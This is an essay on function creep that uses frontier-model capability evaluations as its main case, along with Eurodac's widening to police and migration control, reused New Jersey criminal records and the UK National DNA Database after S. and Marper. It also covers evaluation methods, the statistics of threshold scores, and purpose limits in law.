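# Function creep in AI capability evaluations and how to contain it

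## What function creep is and how frontier AI models are tested

Function creep happens when people gradually start using a system for purposes that nobody openly decided on at the start, and the new uses change the system's character. A company might install an entry system to control which workers can enter its grounds, then use it to track attendance, and later, in a pandemic, to check who is wearing a face mask. Lawyers and scholars of surveillance have mostly applied the term to collections of personal information such as fingerprints, DNA profiles and location data.

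Tests of artificial intelligence can also undergo function creep. Developers and governments run capability evaluations, which test what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can do in dangerous areas such as hacking and biology. These tests, together with the bodies, access rights, rules and decisions attached to them, form an evaluation regime. A score that began as an early warning for engineers may later be used in an advertisement, a speech to a legislature or a licensing rule, none of which the test's designers may have had in mind.

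### A definition and an objection to it

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had examined the concept itself. It proposed defining function creep as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, so nobody can allege creep without some account of its original purpose. The change is imperceptible in that it is hard to notice while it is happening. Koops lists slowness, invisibility and stealth among the connotations of "creep", and the change usually happens in a series of steps, each a small extension of the last. It is transformative because the steps add up to a different kind of system. Putting the entry system on a second factory gate only extends access control, whereas using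 its records to discipline latecomers turns it into a means of supervision. The two changes can look similar from outside, and Koops's point is that a change that seems linear has in fact produced something different.

The change is contestable because nobody presented it as a change, so people who would have objected never got the chance. Koops uses this to distinguish function creep from innovation, which also alters what systems do. In function creep, the new function causes concern partly because of what it is and partly because nobody has acknowledged that it needs discussing. Calling something function creep is therefore both an accusation and a request for debate, though the new use may turn out to be defensible.

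Other definitions are looser. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) emphasizes expansion beyond a mandate without an explicit decision. The lack of a decision is also the easiest part to check, because decisions, unlike imperceptibility, leave documents behind. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on surveillance during the Covid-19 pandemic, separates function creep from mission creep, which is the growth of a project beyond its original aim, particularly when the project outlives the crisis that justified it. The review found 30 works that raised the danger of creep, but the discussion in them was largely speculative and based on extrapolation from older episodes, such as surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such extrapolation is weaker evidence than cases with a documentary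 record.

Naarttijärvi (2025), in *Function Creep, Altered Affordances, and Safeguard Rollbacks*, describes a related process that Koops's definition can miss. In a safeguard rollback, the purpose of a surveillance power stays much the same while its protections weaken. Typically a legislature grants the power with strict limits, and later someone argues that those limits keep it from working. Similarly, a government AI tester might go on measuring hacking ability exactly as before but drop the rule that only a few named staff may access an unreleased model.

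Kornweitz raises a more basic objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. Kornweitz argues that developers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed, so creep is their "modus operandi" rather than an exception. On this view, calling it creep makes a routine event look like a malfunction and suggests that somebody had the system under control beforehand. The term also hides the role of power, because someone had to define the "proper" purpose, and that was usually the stronger party.

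In Kornweitz's main example, the mere possibility of a new use for data put people at risk, even though the data processing itself did not change. The United Nations World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data-analysis company with ties to American intelligence, to streamline its logistics. The food programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data, but Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. A developer deciding whether to lend an unreleased model to a government tester is in far less danger, but it too will act on what it thinks the tester might do later.

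Kornweitz is probably right about how common repurposing is, and anyone designing a regime should expect it, but not all repurposing is alike. In another of the essay's examples, researchers re-examined an algorithm that scored patients' health risks. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and because less money goes to Black patients, it rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. Kornweitz counts the researchers' work as a productive use of function creep. It hardly qualifies under Koops's definition, since the researchers published what they did and the scoring system was still used for its original purpose. Kornweitz and Koops disagree less about facts than about whether the term should cover every new use or only those that escaped discussion. The narrower meaning is more useful for judging a regime, because it directs attention to who made the decision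 and how openly.

An openly legislated change of purpose differs from creep for the same reason. US states set up prescription-monitoring databases as a healthcare tool for prescribers. State laws later explicitly opened them to law enforcement, and in many places they are now used for criminal investigations. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a proposal for records that patients hold themselves, treats this history as function creep. Strictly speaking, it isn't, because each law was a public decision that opponents could fight. But a legislature can approve every step without ever debating the overall change, and in that case the label is partly justified even though every step was lawful.

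Europe's General Data Protection Regulation tries to prevent function creep through the principle of purpose limitation. An organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not process it for an incompatible one. Unless the person consents or a suitable law permits the new use, the organisation must judge compatibility by weighing factors such as the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data and the nature of the data. Kornweitz objects that compatibility stays unclear in practice and that security agencies' broad mandates let them override the principle. The principle also does not cover a model's score on a hacking test, which is not personal data, so a comparable limit for AI testing would have to come from a contract, a statute or the tester's own policy.

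### Who tests frontier models, and how

Developers test their own models during training and before release. Outside evaluators from universities, companies and non-profit organisations also test them, as do government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. These groups overlap. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) stresses that the companies that build and sell AI also play a key part in designing and promoting the tests.

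The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, describes how the institute saw its role as a government tester. It would check companies' claims independently, help developers improve their safeguards, advance the science of testing and keep the government informed about coming risks, including risks to national security. The institute thought the science was too young for its results to certify any system as safe. Because the paper states these purposes and excludes certification, it is a useful baseline for judging later uses of evaluations.

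Testing starts with a risk model, an account of how a capability could lead to harm, such as how coding skill could help someone attack a power grid. Evaluators then choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, since carrying out the real one would do harm. The cheapest method is a set of questions that software marks, often using another AI model to apply a rubric written by human experts. For hacking, the institute often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Evaluators let the model work as an agent in these exercises by giving it scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools, run commands and recover from errors over many steps.

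The more expensive methods involve people. In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model for days, either through a fixed scenario such as a particular crime or with an open goal such as making a lot of money. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute arranged its methods in tiers, starting with automated tests as a screen. These take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and the institute warned against basing strong claims on them alone. A worrying result triggers a week or two of manual work. Only a large jump in capability or a further alarming result leads to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study.

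A model's score depends heavily on how hard the evaluators try. In one benchmark discussed in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. The paper concludes that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one, because a failure may only show that the testers did not find the right approach.

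Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, what safeguards to add and how closely to guard its weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework that ties these decisions to test results. Barnett and Thiergart explain that the frameworks assume milder "precursor" abilities will show up in tests before dangerous ones arrive, which leaves time to act. They doubt this assumption because both kinds of ability could appear together. Many of the decisions depend on a threshold, a test result above which a rule or commitment takes effect. Governments also set thresholds. Under Executive Order 14409, a US model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

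### What a new user can take over

The findings are the easiest part of an evaluation regime to repurpose, because people can repeat a number without its context. Abdu and Jacobs observe that companies and governments simultaneously use evaluations as marketing, tools of governance, and evidence for or against regulation. They recall the headlines when GPT-4 passed the bar exam. Readers took the exam result as news about the practice of law.

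Reuse can ruin test materials. If a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, a high score afterwards may reflect familiarity with the questions. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), cite OpenAI's disclosure that several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training set, and similar contamination of Meta's Llama 2. They consider such decay inevitable under competition and want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone revalidates it. Dangerous-capability tests carry an added risk, because a large set of automatically scored hacking tasks is also close to what a developer would need to train a model to hack.

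To outdo real attackers, evaluators may also need access to a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further for the dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart see this access as a real advantage for evaluators, provided that nobody can steal the weights. Even if the weights are secure, a government body that borrowed such a model to measure its hacking ability could in principle use it to hack, and the developer might find it difficult to tell from the outside whether the model was being tested or used.

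The testing body can itself take on a new function. It has staff, agreements with companies, secure computers and a reputation that would be useful to a regulator, a trade ministry or an intelligence service. A new name proves little about whether its function has changed. The United States publicly announced in June 2025 that its AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, so the renaming itself was easy to notice. Observers need to watch which models the staff test, who asks for the results, and whether companies that volunteered their models to a research partner are now dealing with an enforcer.

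### When a score supports a decision

Repurposing a finding does harm mainly when the finding does not support the new use. Validity for a use is the degree to which evidence supports using a test result for one particular decision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) follows a tradition going back to the measurement theorist Michael Kane and attaches validity to the interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself, although people often speak of a "valid test". Anyone who wants to use a score must first state the inference and the conditions under which it would hold, and then show that those conditions are met. Using the same score for a new decision therefore requires a new argument.

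Suppose a model solves 46 of 100 hacking tasks, and the threshold is 40. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary between samples, is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 36 to 56, so it includes the threshold. A model whose true success rate was exactly 40 percent would solve 46 or more tasks about 13 percent of the time.

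Whether that is good enough depends on what happens when a model passes the threshold. If experts then spend another two weeks with the model, a false alarm wastes two weeks of their time, and a score of 46 is a good reason to look. If the model is banned, a false alarm takes a lawful product off the market, and the score alone does not justify that. Someone who set the threshold at 40 for screening could have been right to do so and still be alarmed to find it in a statute.

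Now suppose a rival model scores 42 and a newspaper or minister ranks it below the first. Both scores have errors, so the standard error of the difference between them is about 7 points (√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7). The gap of 4 is little more than half of that, which is too small to establish the ranking. Giving both models the same 100 tasks helps somewhat, because the comparison can then ignore the tasks on which they agree, but it doesn't help enough. Even if the first model solved everything its rival solved plus four more, all four disagreements would favor the first model one time in sixteen if the two were equally able. Separating true rates of 46 and 42 percent with independent samples would take roughly 1,200 tasks for each model.

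All of this concerns only sampling error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) identifies further questions that can't be answered with an interval, including whether the tasks cover the whole skill or only the part that is easy to score, and whether the score predicts performance in real use. A model's score on a hundred puzzles with hidden flags might be a poor predictor of its ability to attack a hospital's network. Scaffolding also matters, and the jump from 5 to 71 percent in the example is far larger than any sampling error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same procedure to both models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. For example, tools that engineers tuned for one model may hold another back.

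### Criminal records in New Jersey

American criminal records are often used for a purpose their makers did not intend. Police and courts create them to process cases, but private companies gather the data and resell it in background checks to employers and landlords. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, analysed the public and private records of 104 New Jersey residents, interviewed people about them, and found data that was incorrect, misleading or impossible for the person concerned to discover. Lageson defines function creep as the unintended use of data for another purpose. This is broader than Koops's definition, but the evidence is relevant to both.

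*The problem with criminal records* (2024), an earlier study by Lageson and the criminologist Robert Stewart, measured how common the errors are. It compared the official state records of 101 people with two background checks on each person, one from a federally regulated company and one from an unregulated source. The regulated checks had at least one false positive, a charge the person did not have, for 60 percent of participants, and the unregulated checks had at least one for 50 percent. Around nine in ten participants had at least one false negative, a real charge that the check left out.

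Police link a record to a person by fingerprints. Background-check companies use names, aliases and birth dates, Stewart told Maryland Today in *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*. One participant had two drug convictions from decades earlier and had once used an alias. Another man with a long record had used a similar one, and the checks attached his charges, including attempted murder, to the participant, who had trouble finding a decent job for years. Other errors came from charges listed without an outcome. A court can look up how a case ended, but an employer who sees only the charge may assume guilt. Some of the damage comes from carelessness, which better matching would reduce, and the study covers a small group in one state. Still, the fingerprint link and the case outcome made the record reliable for its first use, and both could be lost when it was reused for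 background checks.

*Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (Ameen, Towfiq and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-step test for courts that face a repurposed government system. The steps cover the original lawful purpose, the new purpose, the authority for the new purpose, limits, effects on rights and independent oversight. A shorter version also fits cases outside the courts: what was the original purpose, what was the new use, who decided, and what limit applied? In the New Jersey case, the state used the records to process criminal cases, and private buyers used them to choose employees and tenants. There is no good answer to who decided, since Lageson finds that both the agencies that create the data and the companies that sell it evade accountability. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the regulated checks, but they contained false charges at least as often as the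 unregulated ones.

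## How asylum fingerprints in Eurodac became open to the police

Lawmakers wrote each new use of Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, into a published regulation, so it is easy to find out who decided on it. In New Jersey, nobody could say who had decided on the new use of criminal records. Eurodac began operating in 2003 with the sole purpose of settling which country should handle an asylum claim. Police gained access in 2015, and since June 2026 the database has also been a general tool of migration control.

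### The original purpose

Under the Dublin Convention, which European states signed in 1990, one state is responsible for examining each asylum claim. To work out which, officials need to know whether the applicant has already claimed asylum elsewhere or entered through another country. Applicants often lack identity papers, so the EU's member governments decided to compare fingerprints. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) set up Eurodac to help determine the responsible state and make the convention easier to apply in other ways.

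States had to fingerprint every asylum applicant aged 14 or over, and anyone of that age they caught crossing an external border irregularly and did not turn back. Along with the prints, the central database stored only the person's sex, the place and date of the application or arrest, a reference number and some administrative dates. It held no names. It kept applicants' records for ten years and border-crossers' records for two. Officials who found someone in the country illegally could check that person's prints against those of asylum applicants, but the central unit had to erase the submitted prints afterwards.

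The regulation also contained several use restrictions (clauses that name the permitted or forbidden uses of information), which together seem thorough. Anyone operating Eurodac could process the data only for the purposes of the Dublin Convention. Border-crossers' prints were recorded for the "sole purpose" of comparison with the prints of people who applied for asylum later. States could not search each other's records and received only the results of comparisons. They had to penalise any use contrary to Eurodac's purpose, and officials had to tell people that purpose when taking their prints.

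### How police access became law

In 2013 the EU replaced the regulation with a "recast", its term for a new law that restates an old one with changes. The first article of the recast, *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013), repeated the asylum purpose almost word for word, but a new paragraph allowed national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, to request comparisons with the stored prints. Border-crossers' prints were still stored solely for specified purposes, but these now included law enforcement as well as comparison with later asylum applicants. EMN Belgium (2013), the Belgian branch of a European migration research network, wrote that police would have access for the "single purpose" of dealing with serious crime and terrorism, though Eurodac also kept its asylum purpose.

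In the preamble, lawmakers argued that police fighting terrorism and serious crime needed the fullest and most recent information, and noted that EU governments had been calling for better access to existing databases since 2004. Their most concrete argument concerned latent prints, the traces that people leave on surfaces at a crime scene. Sometimes these are the only evidence, and if the person who left them has no criminal record but once applied for asylum, Eurodac may be the only place to find a match. The lawmakers added a search with latent prints, though they acknowledged that Eurodac's original purpose had never required one.

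The preamble states openly that police access is "a change of the original purpose of Eurodac" and interferes with the right to private life. It also cites the European Commission's 2005 view that the threshold for searching Eurodac must always be significantly higher than for a criminal database, because Eurodac registers people with clean records.

The recast added little to the data Eurodac held and cut the storage time for border-crossers' fingerprints to 18 months, but it widened access to recognised refugees' records. Under the 2000 rules, the system hid these records even from asylum officials and reported no match. Under the recast, police can search them for three years after the person receives protection, and then the system blocks them.

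The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's independent privacy watchdog, objected in 2012 that the Commission had not shown why police needed this access. It argued that a government should not use data for a new purpose just because it already holds the data. A second objection is that police access treats asylum seekers unequally. If a citizen and an asylum seeker, neither with a criminal record, both leave fingerprints in a room where someone is later murdered, police can identify only the asylum seeker, who may be innocent but will still have to explain the print. The lawmakers responded to this concern by saying that evaluations of Eurodac should examine whether police access had led to indirect discrimination against asylum applicants.

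### What police had to do before a search

Under the 2013 rules, a detective in Vienna who wants to check an unidentified fingerprint from a murder scene against Eurodac must first belong to a unit on a national list of those that may request searches. Austria may list only crime-fighting authorities, not agencies that deal exclusively with national-security intelligence.

The crime must also be either a terrorist offence or one that corresponds to the list used for the European arrest warrant and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. That list includes fraud as well as murder, so "serious crime" covers a good deal more than violence.

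Before searching Eurodac, she must also search Austria's own fingerprint databases, then those of all other member states through a 2008 scheme that links them, and then the Visa Information System, which holds data on people who applied for visas. She may search Eurodac only if none of these identifies the person. She can skip the other states' databases if no technical connection exists or if she has reasonable grounds to think they would not help, but she must state those grounds in her request. The preamble also rules out Eurodac searches by a state that has not yet implemented the 2008 scheme for fingerprints.

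Next come the grounds for the search, and she needs all of the following:

- The search is necessary to prevent, detect or investigate a qualifying offence, and an overriding public security concern makes it proportionate.
- It relates to a specific case. Police may not run their unsolved prints through Eurodac as a matter of routine.
- There are reasonable grounds to think that the result will contribute substantially to the case, for example a substantiated suspicion that the killer or the victim had applied for asylum.

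To search Eurodac, a detective must send an electronic request, with reasons, to a verifying authority. The authority checks that every condition is met, then passes the print on to the national access point, the country's single connection to Eurodac. If there is imminent danger, the authority may pass the print on at once and check afterwards. If it then finds that the search was unjustified, everyone who received the information must erase it. Europol has its own verifying unit and faces similar conditions, and it needs permission from the state that supplied a record before it can use the result.

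The verifying authority is probably the weakest part of this procedure. It must itself be responsible for fighting crime, and it may belong to the same organisation as the detective, though it may not take instructions from her unit. The regulation does not require a judge or a data-protection body to approve the search in advance. The strictness of the check therefore depends a lot on how one part of a police force treats requests from another.

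### How often police searched

eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the database, publishes the number of searches each year. The figures below come from its *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*.

| Year | National police | Europol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from July) | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 2016 | 326 | 0 | 326 |
| 2017 | 550 | 114 | 664 |
| 2018 | 296 | 10 | 306 |
| 2019 | 449 | 0 | 449 |
| 2020 | 206 | 2 | 208 |
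| 2021 | 446 | 20 | 466 |
| 2022 | 1,491 | 53 | 1,544 |
| 2023 | 1,592 | 517 | 2,109 |
| 2024 | 858 | 1,129 | 1,987 |
| 2025 | 362 | 741 | 1,103 |

In total, police ran 9,257 searches in ten and a half years, which is few for a whole continent. Police searches made up less than 0.1 percent of Eurodac's traffic in 2025, according to the agency, but this share is not very informative because most of the other traffic is asylum registrations, which would far outnumber even heavy police use. Each search also compares a print with millions of records. Eurodac held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints at the end of 2025, of which about 1.6 million were blocked to police because the people they belong to had received protection more than three years earlier.

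The conditions probably helped keep the numbers low, but the figures can't confirm it, because the annual count leaves out requests that a verifying authority turns down before they reach the central system. Searches rose more than fourfold between 2021 and 2023 under the same conditions, then fell by almost half by 2025, so something other than the law was driving demand. In 2024, according to eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics Report 2024*, German police made 761 of the 858 national searches, and only ten states made any. Some of the others may have lacked the required links to foreign police databases, or may have had no interest. If every force had used Eurodac as readily as Germany's, the total would have been far higher under the same rules.

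The low numbers also raise a question about the original justification. Lawmakers had called it essential for police to have the fullest information, yet in 2025 the national searches produced 35 hits. Hungary accounted for 16 of these with only six searches, because one person can have several records, so at most 25 of the 362 searches can have led to a recorded hit. A hit doesn't necessarily solve a case, and eu-LISA's statistics don't cover what happened afterwards, though identifying one murderer might justify many fruitless searches. Supporters can read the figures as proof that the safeguards work, opponents can read them as proof that police never much needed the access, and both could be right.

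The latent-print search, which asylum officials had never needed, became the main way police use Eurodac. In 2025 it accounted for 844 of the 1,103 searches, or about three-quarters.

### From asylum to migration control

The European Union extended Eurodac again in 2021, with an amendment that set conditions for access for the purposes of the Visa Information System. A much larger change began in 2016, when the Commission proposed a new Eurodac law after large numbers of refugees and migrants had arrived the year before. The proposal became *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024). Its title lists the purposes: applying the EU's rules on asylum, resettlement and temporary protection, identifying people staying illegally, and answering requests from police and Europol.

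The asylum purposes clearly developed from the original one. Identifying people who are staying illegally departs further from it. In 2000, officials could check such a person's fingerprints only to see whether he or she had applied for asylum in another state. The 2024 law makes identification a separate purpose.

The European Union's 2024 regulation also adds a great deal of data. Its preamble provides for facial images, text data, a colour scan of an identity or travel document where available, and a record of whether a person came ashore after a rescue at sea. It also provides for a "security flag" on anyone who appears to threaten internal security. Officials may set the flag only if the person is violent or unlawfully armed, or if there are clear indications of involvement in terrorism or another listed offence. They must erase it if an investigation finds insufficient grounds. The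 minimum age for taking biometric data falls from 14 to six.

Lawmakers gave a separate reason for most of these additions. Facial images, for instance, are for people whose fingertips are damaged or missing, and under the preamble states should prefer fingerprints whenever they can get them. The rescue record is meant to give a more accurate picture of migration. Each reason is plausible on its own, but the preamble also provides for access by visa authorities and by the offices that will screen visa-free travellers, and for statistics that combine Eurodac with three other databases to help control irregular immigration. These uses go well beyond the database's original purpose of working out which country should examine an asylum application.

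The Data Protection Supervisor had asked in 2016 for evidence that facial images were necessary and for a proper assessment of how taking biometrics would affect children. The Supervisor also warned that the wider scope strained purpose limitation. Under the preamble, the system must respect that principle. It stops officials from using data for unlisted purposes, but does little to stop lawmakers from adding new ones.

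The 2024 law keeps designated and verifying authorities for police searches. It is too early to say how well they will work, because eu-LISA's annual figures up to 2025 all cover the old rules. The new system went live on 12 June 2026, together with the EU's wider migration pact. Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* reported that a fault during a scheduled update interrupted service in several countries on the first day, and that member states were connecting gradually. Border authorities are now supposed to complete identity, health and security checks on irregular arrivals within seven days and enter their fingerprints, facial images and document copies in Eurodac. The system shares a biometric matching service and an identity repository with other EU databases, and eu-LISA is working on a tool that will compare identities across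 them. Countries still disagree about which of them should take responsibility for asylum seekers, the problem Eurodac was originally meant to address. In August 2026 Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe* reported that better data on asylum seekers' movements had sharpened this dispute.

### Can an open vote be function creep?

Defenders of these laws have a good reply to the charge of function creep. Creep in Koops's sense is hard to notice, and lawmakers made this change openly. The titles of both later regulations mention law enforcement, and the 2013 preamble acknowledges the change of purpose. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the recast jointly, whereas in 2000 the Council only had to consult Parliament, so police access arguably had stronger democratic backing than the database's original purpose. The 2024 law took eight years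 from proposal to adoption, and eu-LISA's *Eurodac annual activity report 2024 factsheet* (2025) states that the law expands the system's scope. A rule against ever giving an old database a new use would also have let the Council of 2000 bind every later parliament.

This seems right as a description of each vote, but it is less convincing as a defence of the whole sequence, partly because of who bears the consequences. Asylum seekers do not vote in European elections and have no choice about giving their fingerprints. An applicant's record lasts ten years, so if officials fingerprinted someone in 2012 and told them it was for asylum purposes, the record could still be in the database when police gained access in 2015.

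Each law also changed the starting point for the next. In 2013 lawmakers had to justify giving police access to a database built only for asylum. By 2024 police already had access, and lawmakers had to justify only the additions. The expensive work of collecting prints from every applicant and building a central computer had long since been done for another purpose, which made each further use seem cheap. A proposal in 2000 for a police database of millions of people with no criminal record, including photographs of six-year-olds, would probably have been much harder to pass. Parliament never had to vote on that proposal as a whole, which is why the term function creep still partly fits.

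Eurodac's limits bound the police and officials, but not the lawmakers who could change them. The search conditions applied to police, and police searches stayed rare. The "sole purpose" clause and the penalties for misuse applied to officials, and they lasted until lawmakers changed what counted as misuse. A statute that reserved AI test results for research would have the same weakness, because it could restrain the testing body but not the next legislature. Only a higher law can bind a legislature. Under the 2013 preamble, police access must be necessary and proportionate to be compatible with the right to private life, and a court can apply that standard to the legislature as well as to the police.

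## How a court ruling shrank the UK National DNA Database

The UK Parliament had let police keep the DNA profiles of people never convicted of any crime. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated the right to private life, and the government eventually deleted nearly 1.8 million profiles. Neither the ruling nor the law that followed it covered police photographs, which stayed on file and became a searchable collection of faces.

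### Growth from 1995 to 2008

The database opened in April 1995. It holds DNA profiles, which are strings of numbers describing a few highly variable stretches of a person's DNA. Laboratories derive each profile from a physical sample, usually a cheek swab, that contains the person's whole genome. Software compares the profiles of known people with those from blood, saliva and other traces at crime scenes.

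At first, police generally took samples from people they had charged with a recordable offence, a category that covers every crime punishable by prison and some lesser ones. If a court acquitted the person or prosecutors dropped the case, police had to destroy the sample and the profile. In 2000 the Court of Appeal rejected DNA evidence in a murder case and a rape case because police should already have destroyed the profiles. Parliament removed the duty to destroy samples and profiles in 2001, when the database held about a million profiles. Another law, in force from April 2004, let police take samples on arrest, before any charge. The database held about 2.5 million profiles by then and 5.6 million by March 2009.

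A person without a conviction could get their profile deleted from the database only by persuading a chief constable that their case was exceptional. According to official figures, police added about 5.5 million profiles in the ten years from April 2002 and deleted 2,386 under this procedure, or one for every 2,300 they added.

The database's purpose was still to solve crimes, but Parliament changed whose profiles police could hold and for how long. That change fits Naarttijärvi's idea of a safeguard rollback better than Koops's definition of function creep.

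### The case of S. and Marper

In January 2001 police in Sheffield arrested S., an 11-year-old boy, for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him that June. In March 2001 police arrested Michael Marper on a charge of harassing his partner. The couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. Police had taken fingerprints and DNA samples from both S. and Marper and refused to destroy them.

The English courts sided with the police. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) records one argument they heard against keeping the samples, which was that someone might one day use them unlawfully and that profiles alone would serve the purpose. A Court of Appeal judge replied that laboratories needed the samples to check for errors and upgrade old profiles. The judge added that any future change in law or practice would have to respect human rights,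 and that courts should not assume officials would break the law.

The European Court took the worry about future uses more seriously. It held that storing the material interfered with private life even if nobody ever looked at it, partly because genetics was advancing too quickly for anyone to predict what the samples might reveal. Police had already found new uses for the profiles, such as searching for relatives of an unknown offender.

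An interference can still be lawful if it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and the Court accepted that fighting crime was one. According to JUSTICE's *S and Marper v UK [2008]*, a summary by a British legal charity, the judges considered only whether police could justify keeping the data of people who had been suspected but not convicted, rather than whether DNA databases are justified in general.

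All 17 judges at the European Court of Human Rights found that the police could not indefinitely keep the DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. They called the power "blanket and indiscriminate" because it treated a child accused of a minor offence in the same way as an adult accused of murder. It also had no time limit and no independent review of refusals to delete. Within the Council of Europe, only England, Wales and Northern Ireland allowed indefinite retention on this scale. Scotland kept unconvicted people's profiles only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, normally for three years. The Court also objected to the stigma of treating people presumed innocent like convicts, which it considered especially harmful to children.

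The government's best evidence was a count from September 2005. The database then held about 181,000 profiles that police would have had to destroy under the old rules, and about 8,250 of them (4.6 percent) had later matched material from crime scenes, including those of 109 murders. The judges accepted that the wider database had helped to solve crimes, but noted that the figures did not show how many matches led to convictions or how many depended on keeping everyone's profile forever. In most of the cases the government described, the suspect's DNA had matched a trace from an earlier crime. Police can find such a match by checking a new profile once against stored traces, without keeping the profile afterwards.

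The ruling left the British government to choose a remedy, under the supervision of the other member states, and did not itself delete any profiles. The Labour government passed a law that would have let police keep most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years, but lost power before bringing it into force. The coalition that followed preferred rules closer to Scotland's. Meanwhile, police kept adding profiles, about 1.4 million in the three years from April 2009, and the database reached roughly 7 million.

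### The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012

The coalition's Protection of Freedoms Act took effect in England and Wales on 31 October 2013. It sets retention periods according to the outcome of the case and the seriousness of the offence. Serious offences are those on a statutory list, mainly violent, sexual and terrorist crimes and burglary. The limits for unconvicted people apply only to those with no earlier conviction.

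| Person | How long police may keep the profile and fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Adult convicted of any recordable offence | Indefinitely |
| Under-18 with a first conviction for a minor offence | Five years, plus the length of any custodial sentence; indefinitely if that sentence is five years or more |
| Person charged with a serious offence but not convicted | Three years, and a judge may add two |
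| Person arrested for a serious offence but not charged | Three years if the Biometrics Commissioner agrees, otherwise not at all |
| Person arrested for or charged with a minor offence but not convicted | Not at all once the case is over |

Police can keep samples for a much shorter time, whoever they come from. Knowledge Hub's *DNA and Fingerprint Provisions* explains that police must destroy a sample within six months, which leaves time to derive a profile, unless they need the sample as evidence. The English courts had rejected this less intrusive option. Once a sample is destroyed, nobody can test it for a disease or a family trait, even if a later law permits such tests.

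The Act also limits use of the material to national security, terrorist investigations, the prevention, detection and prosecution of crime, and identifying a dead person or the person the material came from. This rules out uses such as medical research or checks by employers. But a similar restriction already applied when police kept S.'s and Marper's data, and the European Court had said that "prevention or detection of crime" could be read very broadly. The retention periods changed the database far more than the limits on use did.

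Chief police officers can override those periods by making a national security determination, which originally let them keep an unconvicted person's data for two years at a time. The Register (2016) reported that in October 2015 police held about 7,800 people's data on national security grounds, and that about 55 percent of those people had not been charged with or convicted of a recordable offence. Police had been slow to adopt the guidance, so the legal time limit on some records ran out before anyone had made a determination.

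The Act created an independent Biometrics Commissioner to review these determinations, who can order police to destroy material they do not need. The Home Secretary appointed the first commissioner in March 2013, according to the Biometrics Commissioner's *Annual Report 2014* (2014). The commissioner also decides whether police may keep data from people arrested for serious offences but never charged, and still has to press forces to follow the rules. In a farewell report for 2024 to 2025, the commissioner described inconsistent police practice in applications that concern children.

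### What the government deleted, and the effect on detection

The government made most of the deletions before the Act took effect. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report*, Brokenshire (2013) reported the removal of 1,766,000 DNA profiles and 1,672,000 fingerprint records taken from innocent adults and children. About 480,000 of the profiles came from children, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *1.7m DNA Profiles Cut From Database*. The Home Office's *National DNA Database annual report 2012 to 2013* reports that officials also destroyed 7,753,000 physical samples. In *Was this an ending?*, Skinner and Wienroth describe this as one of the largest destructions of human-derived samples ever.

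By March 2014 the database had shrunk to about 5.7 million profiles. It has since grown because police keep adding people with convictions. The Scottish Government gives an estimate of 6.03 million individuals for March 2024. The earlier totals count some people more than once, so the database may now cover about as many people as it did before the deletions, but a larger share of them have convictions.

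Ministers defending the old rules had warned that deletion would let criminals escape. The overall results show little sign of this. In the Home Office's *National DNA Database annual report* for the first year of the new rules, the minister reported no drop in what the database produced. *The UK National DNA Database*, an academic review of ten official reports, found that 63.3 percent of newly added crime-scene profiles matched a person on the database, slightly more than before the deletions.

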